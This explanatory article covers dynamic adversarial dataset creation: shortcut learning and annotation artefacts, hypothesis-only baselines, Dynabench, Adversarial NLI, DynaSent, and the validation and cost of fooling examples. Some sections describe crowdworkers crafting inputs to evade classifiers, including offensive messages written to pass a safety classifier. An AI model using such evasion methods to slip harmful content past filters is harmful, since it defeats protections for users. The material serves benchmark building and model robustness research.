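# Dynamic adversarial dataset creation: DynaSent, Dynabench and shortcut learning in language benchmarks

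## Annotation artefacts and the case for writing examples against a model

Dynamic adversarial data collection is a method for building datasets to train and test language models. People write examples that a current model gets wrong but other people get right. Researchers train a new model with those examples added, the writers try to fool the new model, and the cycle repeats. The method responds to a problem that became prominent in 2018, when two research groups showed that popular benchmarks written by paid online workers contained accidental cues that let a model score well without doing the task. DynaSent, a sentiment benchmark from 2020, is one of the resulting datasets. Workers wrote part of it on a web platform called Dynabench.

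A model that scores well in this way has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on a dataset but fails when an accidental correlation in that dataset no longer holds. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good enough sign of "cow" in the training pictures. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons in the training pictures, so no test set from the same source could have shown which rule the network had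 learned. Most benchmarks have this kind of test set, because they take it at random from the same collection as the training data.

An annotation artefact is a regularity that annotators leave in a dataset by the way they write or label it, and that a model can use as a shortcut. The cues in language benchmarks mostly come from the people who wrote the examples, unlike the link between cows and grass, which also exists outside the dataset.

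### Three tasks and how workers wrote the data

In three-way sentiment analysis, a model labels a sentence positive, negative or neutral based on what it conveys about the author's opinion. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes the review sentence "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later", which four of five readers judged neutral but an early model labelled negative.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". That pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers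 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, contributed to its 570,152 pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A successor, Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI), used a similar procedure but took its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

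In extractive question answering, a model must find the stretch of a passage that answers a question. For a passage stating that precipitation "falls under gravity", the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". This example comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which workers wrote more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. They were asked to write five questions per paragraph in around four minutes.

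Someone who has to write sentences at that pace will soon settle on a few reliable strategies. The quickest way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to say that they are asleep. To write a neutral sentence, one can add a purpose that the caption leaves open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who coined "annotation artifacts" as NLI researchers now use the term, suggest that saving time in this way may explain the patterns they found. They also suspect that the instructions played a part. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment by turning "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly tied to entailment. The guidelines' neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became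 characteristic of the neutral class.

The number of writers also matters. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) reported that 380 annotators wrote 402,517 MNLI examples and 84 wrote the 5,457 questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz dataset. One person wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA examples. They tested whether BERT, a widely used language model of the time, learned patterns specific to individual writers. When they moved all the work of five less prolific OpenBookQA writers into the test set, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether those questions were simply harder, they took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved a small share of each writer's held-out examples into training. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, a similar quiz dataset, which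 inherent difficulty would not explain.

In MNLI the same check changed little. Personal habits therefore matter a good deal in the two small quiz datasets and much less in the larger MNLI. SNLI had thousands of contributors and, as the next results show, even stronger cues than MNLI, so its artefacts probably come from strategies that many workers adopted independently, which recruiting more people would not remove.

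### The hypothesis-only results of 2018

NLI allows an unusually clean test for artefacts. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a model given only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Researchers call a model given only part of each example a partial-input baseline. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on hypotheses alone. Working in parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with a neural sentence encoder in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Both models were far more accurate than guessing the most common label.

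| Accuracy (%) without the premise | Commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, unseen genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

(Poliak and colleagues' MNLI figures are for the development set.)

Single words carried part of the signal. Poliak and colleagues measured it with the conditional probability of a label *l* given a word *w*,

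p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

which should sit near one third for an uninformative word when three labels are equally common. For "sleeping" and contradiction it was 0.88, over 108 occurrences. For "Nobody" it was 1.00, over 52. Length helped too: Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer, presumably because workers often made an entailment by deleting words from the caption. No one word was frequent enough to explain much by itself. The classifiers added up many small habits.

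Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, and on six of them the hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label. The biggest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the only two of the ten whose hypotheses people had written to fit a given premise and label. But the model also beat the baseline on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, scoring 86.6% against 65.4%. This was partly because some hypotheses, such as "The campaign was sentient", can be rejected without a premise by using knowledge about the world, which is arguably fair for a model to use.

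High hypothesis-only accuracy shows that cues are available, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples their premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong models of the day scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this, although the easy examples may also be easier for reasons unrelated to artefacts, and 72.7% is still far above chance.

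Adversarial filtering deletes the easy examples from a dataset, but Gururangan and colleagues explained that this can backfire. If a filter removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue that the answer is not contradiction. They preferred to balance cues across labels, and suggested that future projects might use a model to flag overused tricks as annotators write. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists the options under discussion at the time: more varied writing, filtering, and annotation over several rounds.

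### Writing against a model

In dynamic adversarial collection, people write examples to fool a model chosen by the researchers, called the target model. A writer composes an example with a particular label in mind, submits it and immediately sees the model's prediction. If the prediction is wrong, other people label the example too, a step called validation. If their label matches the one the writer intended, the example is a fooling example. The researchers set some fooling examples aside as a test set, add others to the training data and train the next target model, which completes one round. In standard collection, the procedure used for SNLI, people write examples without interacting with a model.

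The argument for writing examples against a model is that they can make its shortcuts useless. Suppose a model treats "nobody" in a hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. A person who notices this, or stumbles on it, can write an example where the cue misleads the model. Given the premise "The hall is empty", for instance, "Nobody is in the hall" is an entailment. Such examples then go into the training data. In Poliak and colleagues' count, all 52 uses of "Nobody" fell in contradictions, so adding 52 entailed and 52 neutral hypotheses with the same word would lower the probability of contradiction given the word from 1 to 52/156, or one third. The word would then carry no information about the label, and a model trained on the larger set would gain nothing from the old rule. Once the trick stopped working, writers would have to look for another weakness. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench*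 (2020) makes the same argument with a cue from questions about images, where the answer to "how many" is frequently "2".

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) recorded a similar sequence in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would classify as safe. They collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier between rounds. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages by the standard method. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages and in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those from the three adversarial rounds. The word "not" became more common, rising from 2.8% in the standard set to 9.8% in round three. Workers' average score for beating the system fell over the three rounds from 4.56 out of five to 2.56 and then 1.6.

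Most of the drop in profanity came in round one, before any retraining on adversarial data, because the starting model already caught swearing. The falling scores are better evidence that retraining fixed weaknesses. In the later rounds workers had to get past the original model as well as the newest one, but this made the task little harder, since the original model alone stopped fewer than 1% of messages. When workers next had to write offensive replies inside a conversation, their average score against the round-three model rose again, to 2.89, because they had found a new weakness in sentences that are harmless alone but cruel as replies.

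### What the argument assumes

Writers have to be able to find the cue a model relies on. Some cues, such as swearing, are easy to think of, but Geirhos and colleagues point to image features that networks use and people can barely see. Similarly, a writer would struggle to notice the cues if a language model added up dozens of faint regularities in length and word choice, though trial and error against live predictions may turn up a counterexample that nobody could have planned.

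The labels on fooling examples also have to be correct, but the procedure tends to collect wrong ones. An example counts as a success whenever the writer and the model disagree, even if the model is right and the writer is wrong. Take a two-label task in which the model errs on 10% of examples and writers mislabel 5%, independently. They disagree on 14% of all examples written (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), and nearly a third of those disagreements are the writer's mistake. This share grows as models improve, because models make fewer errors while writers mislabel as often as before. The validation step is there to catch these mistakes.

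A subtler requirement is that the habits of adversarial writers must not become artefacts themselves. Potts and colleagues expect that individual workers "will happen upon specific strategies and repeat them", with or without a model in the loop. The increased use of "not" in Dinan and colleagues' data may be an example. Their safe messages came from ordinary small talk that had not been written to be tricky, so a model could learn that negation signals offence. The same danger arises with "nobody". If writers supply only counterexamples and the next model trains on those alone, the word will predict the opposite label, as it does under filtering.

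Mixing old and new data avoids the reversal, but the next model may relearn the cue from the older examples. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, while the first round of Adversarial NLI, the best-known application of the method to inference, added 16,946. A few thousand counterexamples may not outweigh a cue that runs through half a million pairs. Over many rounds, models may also forget what they learned earlier while writers concentrate on the latest weakness. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this risk in *Dynabench* and recommend testing on every past round as well as the newest. If that is done, they argue, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit". Most projects have run only three or four rounds, which is far from that limit, and reaching it would require all the other assumptions to hold.

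### From Beat the Machine to Dynabench

Researchers were paying people to fool models before the NLI findings. In 2011, *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, asked workers to find web pages that a commercial-style classifier for hate speech or adult content would get wrong. The bonus, up to 50 cents, grew with the model's confidence in its mistake, because the researchers wanted errors that routine checks would miss. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were classifier errors, against 9% of the pages reviewers inspected in a sample spread across the model's confidence scores. For adult content the figures were over 25% and 16%. The design took several attempts. Workers got confused without immediate feedback, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The purpose was to discover failures, and the researchers warned that training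 too heavily on a model's worst mistakes "can be catastrophic for learning".

Language researchers adopted the contest format in 2017, without a repair stage, in the Build It Break It shared task, described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao et al., 2017). Teams of "builders" submitted systems, and teams of "breakers" made small edits to existing sentences, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. One example changes "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still positive although "mad" suggests otherwise. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each sentiment system. The organisers found some of the breakers' labels questionable and called for outside validation in future.

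Dinan and colleagues supplied one in 2019, replacing the expert teams with crowdworkers and retraining after each round. Later that year, in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues applied the loop to inference at a much larger scale, with 162,865 training examples over three rounds. In response to Geva and colleagues' finding, they reserved some writers for the test set so that a model could not benefit from knowing their style.

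Dynabench opened on 24 September 2020 as a common platform for such projects, run by Facebook's AI laboratory (now Meta AI) with university partners. It began with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The platform was a response both to artefacts and to how quickly models were outgrowing benchmarks. Meta AI estimated that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but about one year to beat them on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. In the launch announcement, the laboratory promised a process that "cannot saturate". A few months later, Kiela and colleagues presented faster progress through dynamic collection only as a hypothesis, and they conceded that it could produce unnatural data or data too closely fitted to the target model. Sentiment analysis was deliberately chosen to test the idea because many people in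 the field regarded the task as solved.

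## Choosing the target model and running the writing task

A round begins with the choice of a target model. For each round of Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues wanted the strongest model they could train. In round 1 they used BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI. In round 2 they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, and added two datasets to the training data: the round 1 data and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset converted to the NLI format. In round 3 they used RoBERTa again and added the round 2 data.

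### A weak or a strong target

With a strong target model, writers spend less time on weaknesses that better models no longer have. Kiela and colleagues recommend using the best models available, because data written against them is more likely to help future models too.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how much harder the writing task becomes with a stronger target model. They asked workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages that a model would answer wrongly, and collected 12,000 questions against each of three targets: BiDAF, which predates large pretrained language models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. A task of up to five winning questions took about nine minutes on average against BiDAF and eleven or twelve against the other two. The test questions written against RoBERTa were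 also harder for people, who scored 73.7 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap between answers, compared with 78.5 on those written against BiDAF.

The harder questions, written against RoBERTa, were little better as training data than those written against BiDAF. A RoBERTa model scored 22.1 on the questions written against RoBERTa after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, 39.9 after training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on 10,000 written against RoBERTa. Training on the BiDAF questions also lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD questions less, to 80.0, compared with 72.1 after training on the RoBERTa questions and 82.8 after training on SQuAD itself.

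A test set needs a strong target model if it is to stay useful for long. RoBERTa could reach 73.2 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score, so that test set left little room for improvement from the start. A project that mainly needs training data can save money by using a weaker target.

### One model or several

Some of the mistakes that writers find are specific to a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They had kept only questions that the original targets got wrong, but the retrained copies gave exactly the right answer to between 11% and 20% of them. The researchers suggested using an ensemble, a group of models, to depend less on any one run.

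From round 2 onwards, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds and drew one at random each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. A trick that works on only one model out of five, for example, will fail four times in five, which gives the writer a reason to look for something more general. However, an example still counts if it fools only the model drawn for that turn. A stricter rule would require it to fool all of them, but more attempts would fail.

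Changing the seed also does not fix weaknesses that all RoBERTa models share. The retrained copies in *Beat the AI* still missed most of the questions, partly because the questions were hard and presumably also because the copies had the same weaknesses as the original model. Kiela and colleagues therefore used two models with different architectures for a fourth round of NLI, collected on Dynabench. If the data begins to depend too heavily on the target model, they recommend using many architectures and several seeds of each. They add that an ensemble can represent future models only if its members are already fairly good at the task.

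### Source text

Writers of NLI examples also need premises. Rounds 1 and 2 of Adversarial NLI used Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters. These were much longer than the photo captions in SNLI because the researchers expected longer passages to lead to harder examples. Each round used new passages. Round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and WikiHow instructions to test how well models handled unfamiliar kinds of text.

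The passages influenced what people wrote. Wikipedia articles often give dates in their first line, and in the development sets 30% of round 1 hypotheses and 27% of round 2 hypotheses contained a number, compared with only 15% in round 3. Negation rose from 6% of hypotheses in round 1 to 10% in round 2 and 14% in round 3, but it was also far more common in the round 3 passages. Such changes therefore reflect only partly what the target models found difficult.

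In sentiment analysis there is no premise, so a writer may start from nothing, although most DynaSent writers could edit a real review sentence.

### The writing task

A writer in Adversarial NLI received a passage and a target label. Depending on the label, the instructions required a hypothesis that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. The writer submitted a hypothesis and saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the wrong label, the writer stopped and explained why the model might have failed. Otherwise the writer tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.

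In one example, a news passage reported that a motorcyclist was critically ill after colliding with a lamppost. The writer had to write a statement that the passage entailed, and submitted "The Lamppost was stationary." The model labelled it neutral, but two other people agreed with the writer. The explanation was that lampposts don't typically move.

The probabilities show writers their partial progress. If a rewording lowers the model's confidence in the correct label from 95% to 60%, the writer knows to continue in that direction, even though the model is still right. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) gave writers more time to learn from this feedback by asking for ten hypotheses about the same passage, with a live prediction after each. They found that this led to harder examples.

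### Paying for verified successes

When a writer's label disagreed with the model's, Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only if other people had confirmed the writer's label, because a bonus for every disagreement would also reward wrong labels. They raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

Potts and colleagues used similar rules for DynaSent. Workers had ten attempts to fool the model and were paid $0.30 for the task whether or not they succeeded, plus another $0.30 if validation confirmed a fooling example. They first had to answer comprehension questions correctly. When the model's prediction differed from the intended label, the interface asked them to confirm that they had fooled it. The researchers temporarily excluded workers who repeatedly failed to produce valid fooling examples. Even so, workers claimed a success after two attempts on average, while only about 19% of the sentences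 they entered turned out to be fooling examples, so their own claims would have been a poor basis for a bonus.

### Dynabench and Dynatask

Dynabench shows writers live predictions and probabilities, and an "inspect model" button shows how much each word or word fragment contributed to the prediction. The button uses integrated gradients, a method that starts from a blank input, moves step by step towards the real text and adds up how strongly each piece changes the model's score along the way. This may help writers notice cues they would not think of themselves. Writers can also explain why their label is correct and why the model failed or, if it did not fail, why it might have.

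Anyone can try to fool a model on the site, and a tool called Mephisto connects paid Mechanical Turk workers to the same system. For hate speech, where context is hard to judge, the organisers instead hired analysts and gave them training and feedback throughout. Kiela and colleagues expect language experts to become essential as models get harder to fool.

At first, each new task on Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) replaced this with a short configuration file that someone can write in minutes. For NLI, the file defines the passage and hypothesis as text, gives the label three options, and requires the model to return a label and its probabilities. The system uses the file to generate the writing page, the validation page and the software for hosting models. The task's owner can put any number of models in the loop, including none,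 change the instructions at any time, and open a new round with different passages and models. By 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks, including private ones, and 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers.

The file also has to say what counts as a model error. This is simple when there are three labels, but less so when the model picks its answer out of a passage. Dynatask offers an exact match, a threshold on word overlap, or a question to the worker. The usual overlap measure is

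F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer and R is the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. In *Beat the AI* the model won if F1 was above 0.4, so that "New York City" would pass for "New York".

This rule can hide real errors. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions on Dynabench for a shared task. They judged that in ten cases the model was wrong but the system scored it as right, mainly because of the overlap rule. Asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", when the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". All four of the model's words are in the correct answer, which has seven, so P is 1, R is 4/7 and F1 is about 0.73. This kind of scoring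 error misleads the writer about what the model can do and loses them a bonus.

### How effort and cost grow

Nie and colleagues recorded how much work each round took. The verified model error rate in the table is the number of model errors that other people confirmed, divided by the total number of examples written.

| Adversarial NLI | Verified model error rate | Tries, mean (median) | Seconds per verified example, mean (median) |
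|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| Round 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| Round 3, all sources | 8.6% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| Round 3, Wikipedia only | 6.9% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the error rate more than halved and the work per example nearly doubled. The higher limit on tries may have raised the mean, but the median also doubled, to four, still below the old limit of five. On the Wikipedia passages in round 3, writers needed more tries than in round 2 and succeeded less often, although they took slightly less time on average. Round 3 as a whole looks no harder than round 2 because the new genres were evidently easier to use against the model.

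The error rate dropped most when the researchers replaced BERT with RoBERTa, so the adversarial training data probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. From round 2 to round 3, when the architecture stayed the same, the rate on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

Wallace and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, collecting 20 rounds of NLI examples about ten passages. One group of workers faced a fixed RoBERTa model, and another faced a copy that the researchers retrained after every round on all the examples collected so far. Workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the retrained one less often as the rounds went on. Since both groups worked on the same passages over the same period, retraining is the most likely cause of the difference. The researchers used only ten passages so that they could see many rounds of improvement in a short time,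 but this left the model far less to learn than in a full-sized project.

More failed attempts mean higher costs. Kiela and colleagues, citing figures from the datasets' creators, estimate that writing and validating an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The SNLI and MNLI examples at those prices were also separately validated, so validation alone does not explain the difference. *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000 for 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each, including worker training, but the researchers checked only the development and test questions for answerability. Kiela and colleagues expect costs to keep rising from round to round, but argue that the money is well spent if each example is worth more to researchers and the benchmarks last longer.

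### Help for writers

Giving writers a draft is one way to reduce the cost. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested generative annotation assistants. The writer highlights an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and BART, a text-generating model, proposes a question for it. The writer can accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. The target model was ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, which they had trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* questions and additional machine-written questions. It was the best question-answering model on Dynabench at the time.

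The researchers trained the assistant on SQuAD, on the *Beat the AI* questions or on both. They also varied whether its suggestions began with the questions to which it gave the highest probability, those that the target answered worst or those on which the target was least confident. In some settings the system also suggested the answer. There were 20 settings, including comparisons without an assistant or a target, with 2,000 validated questions in each. Writers could submit questions that the target answered correctly, but they earned a bonus for those that fooled it. The table shows settings in which writers tried to fool the target, with an assistant trained on the *Beat the AI* questions.

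| Help given to writers | Median seconds per question | Verified model error rate | Seconds per fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 4,863 |
| Questions, most likely first | 54.2 | 3.1% | 2,458 |
| Questions, worst for the target first | 63.9 | 6.3% | 1,262 |
| Answers and questions, most likely first | 38.5 | 5.6% | 988 |
| Answers and questions, worst for the target first | 44.2 | 9.5% | 668 |

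A single fooling example took about 81 minutes of work without an assistant and 11 minutes with the best one. When assistants suggested only questions, starting with those on which the target model was least confident, the median writing time rose to 72.1 seconds, presumably because such questions were hard to fix. These assistants still saved time per fooling example because more of the questions succeeded.

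The questions that fooled the target most often were not the best training data. Models trained on questions from the setting with suggested answers and the most likely questions first scored highest on the test questions written against BERT and RoBERTa (40.3 and 30.7, compared with 34.2 and 26.9 for models trained on questions written without help). But they scored lower than the models trained on unassisted questions on the test questions written against BiDAF (49.7 compared with 53.0) and on average over a wider collection of question-answering datasets (55.9 compared with 58.8). The gains came on tests from the same source as the assistant's own training questions, so some of the benefit may come from the similarity between them. An assistant that suggests questions to everyone could also introduce its own artefacts.

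Romero Diaz and colleagues, who have postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, had no such assistant. Of their 100 questions, 45 fooled the model before outside validation, which suggests that expertise helps, although they could skip passages that looked hopeless. Each success took 25 minutes and 37 seconds when they worked alone, about 46 person-minutes in pairs and about 74 in groups of three. The elapsed time was between 23 and 26 minutes in all three cases, so working together was hardly any faster, though they found it less tedious.

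Practice seemed to help, as the share of solo questions that fooled the model rose from zero to 61% over four sessions. Questions about names, dates or anything else with a short answer usually failed to fool it. The writers did better with questions that combined "what" and "why", drew on separate parts of the passage, or concerned something mentioned several times. They recommend trial runs before collection starts, passages on subjects that the writers know, and a running list of strategies that work. The list would save time but also encourage people to repeat the same tricks.

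They also found that the pressure to fool a strong model led writers to produce questions nobody would normally ask. One of their questions begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They suggest that platforms score questions for naturalness to give writers a reason to avoid such questions.

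## Checking the labels and drawing the test set

Other people have to confirm the writer's label before a disagreement between the writer and the model counts as a model error. This step matters more as models improve.

### Why model errors attract label errors

In the earlier two-label example, writers mislabelled 5% of examples, the model got 10% wrong, and nearly a third of the disagreements between writers and model were the writers' mistakes. The table below gives the counts for 1,000 submissions and adds a model that finds the true label 98% of the time. With the better model, the number of examples that really fool it falls from 95 to 19, while the number that only appear to because they are mislabelled rises from 45 to 49. Label errors then make up 72% of the apparent successes.

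| Of 1,000 submissions, 50 of them mislabelled | Model 90% accurate | Model 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, model wrong (real success) | 95 | 19 |
| Label wrong, model right (false success) | 45 | 49 |
| Label errors among apparent successes | 32% | 72% |
| Label right, model right | 855 | 931 |
| Label wrong, model wrong in the same way | 5 | 1 |
| Label errors where writer and model agree | 0.6% | 0.1% |

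If writers mislabel a share *w* of examples and the model errs on a share *m*, the share of label errors among apparent successes is

*w*(1 − *m*) / [*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)*m*].

This equals one half when *m* = *w*. When a model makes fewer mistakes than the writers, most of its apparent errors are the writers' mistakes.

The same selection helps the researchers when the writer and the model agree. As the last row of the table shows, label errors are much rarer in these examples than in the submissions as a whole. This supports Nie and colleagues' decision to put the examples that the model got right straight into the Adversarial NLI training set and ask people to check only the model's apparent errors.

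The calculation assumes that writers and models make mistakes independently, but a convoluted sentence may confuse both. When a task has three labels, the writer and the model can also be wrong in different ways, which adds a few more false successes.

In Adversarial NLI, the share of apparent errors that other people failed to confirm rose after round 1:

| Adversarial NLI | Model disagreed with writer | Other people confirmed the error | Disagreements not confirmed |
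|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| Round 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| Round 3, all sources | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |
| Round 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 53% |

These figures fit the mechanism but do not isolate it, because the passages, the pay and the number of tries also changed between rounds. The people checking can also misread a difficult example that the writer labelled correctly, so an unconfirmed error is not always a label error. The calculation predicts that unconfirmed disagreements should stay at about the same share of all examples as the model improves, but they fell from 11.4% in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2. The writers may have become more careful, or some of the unconfirmed cases may have been real model errors, which became rarer with a better model.

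Wallace and colleagues tested a related question in a more controlled way, asking whether writing against a model produces more examples that people dispute. One group wrote against a fixed model, another against a retrained model, and a third wrote about the same passages without a model. Each group produced 11,000 hypotheses, and other people checked all of them. The checks removed 30% of the hypotheses written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the retrained one. Writing against a model therefore added five to seven percentage points to the 30% removed without one. Because every hypothesis was checked, these figures do not include the extra label errors that come from looking only at disagreements with the model.

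### How many people must agree

In Adversarial NLI, two validators labelled each example that the model appeared to get wrong. If both agreed with the writer, Nie and colleagues accepted the example. If only one did, a third validator broke the tie. If two validators agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the example could go only into the training set. Nie and colleagues discarded examples on which nobody agreed.

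Wallace and colleagues required stronger agreement. At least three workers labelled each example without seeing the writer's label. If all three agreed, the researchers kept the example. Otherwise they asked two more people and kept it only if four of the five agreed. They also removed any example that more than one person flagged as spam or badly garbled. No worker could both write and validate, so that seeing how others wrote would not influence anyone's judgement.

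The rules differ most on examples that divide readers. The next table gives the chance that an example passes with the writer's label, assuming that validators are a random sample of readers and answer independently. The last column uses the four-of-five rule that Potts and colleagues applied to DynaSent's test sets.

| Readers who would choose the writer's label | Two validators and a tie-breaker | Three of three, or else four of five | Four of five |
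|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| 70% | 78% | 56% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 4% | 3% |

Even the tie-breaker rule works well if validators make only occasional, unrelated mistakes. Suppose each validator errs 5% of the time on the 19 real successes and 49 false ones against the 98% accurate model. Nearly all of the real successes would pass, and on average fewer than one of the false ones would. But people often misread the same sentence in the same way. If half of all readers would make the writer's mistake on ten of the 49 false successes, about five of those ten would pass, and more than a fifth of the accepted examples would be mislabeled. Adding validators of the same kind helps less with such sentences than with careless slips, although a stricter threshold would still remove most of these sentences.

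The published agreement figures for Adversarial NLI suggest that many examples needed the tie-breaker. Validators agreed with the writer 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. For every example in the development and test sets, at least one of the first two validators agreed with the writer. The round 1 average therefore implies that both agreed on about 72% of the examples and only one did on the other 28%. That second share rose to about 31% in round 2 and 32% in round 3. If Nie and colleagues had required both validators to agree with the writer, they would have lost nearly a third of these examples.

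Adversarial NLI compares its agreement figures with those for SNLI (85.8%) and MNLI (85.2%), and they look almost the same. The comparison favors Adversarial NLI because its development and test sets leave out the examples on which validators overruled the writer. Still, the remaining labels seem fairly good. A linguist examined 500 development examples from each round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

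In question answering, a word-overlap threshold such as the 40% F1 in *Beat the AI* can't replace these checks, because it only measures how closely the model's answer matches the writer's. It doesn't show whether the writer's answer is right or whether the passage answers the question.

### When readers really disagree

Validators sometimes disagree because of carelessness, but sometimes because the sentence is ambiguous. For example, three of five validators labelled the DynaSent sentence "Prices are basically like garage sale prices." positive, one negative and one neutral. The writer may be praising the low prices, suggesting poor quality, or just describing the price level. A simple majority rule labels the sentence positive and treats the other two answers as mistakes, while a four-of-five rule keeps it out of the test set. Either rule hides the disagreement unless the dataset includes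 each validator's response, as DynaSent does.

Nie and colleagues give an example of a disputed label that did enter a development set. The passage defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer and two validators labeled this a contradiction, but a third validator chose neutral. The neutral label is defensible, since the passage never rules out throwing an axe, but a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

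Wallace and colleagues avoided many such disputes by asking only whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. The three people who labelled the melee example would all have given the same answer to that question. However, this coarser task no longer tests whether a model can tell a contradiction from a statement that the passage leaves open.

Filtering by agreement also raises the human score on a test set. If at least four of five people agreed on every label, their average accuracy against the majority label must be at least 80%. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem when they built a separate test set of 1,000 examples from experts. They collected 15 labels for each example and removed the 21 examples that nine or fewer people had labelled as intended. They then collected five new labels per example to measure human accuracy, which was 93.2%. The remaining examples are still ones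 on which people mostly agree, but the new labels were not used to select them.

A test set without disputed examples can't show whether a model recognises ambiguity. If researchers also remove disputed examples from the training set, the model gets little evidence that people disagree about some sentences, and it may be too confident in labelling them. Adversarial filtering can instead leave too many disputed examples, because those are also hard for a model.

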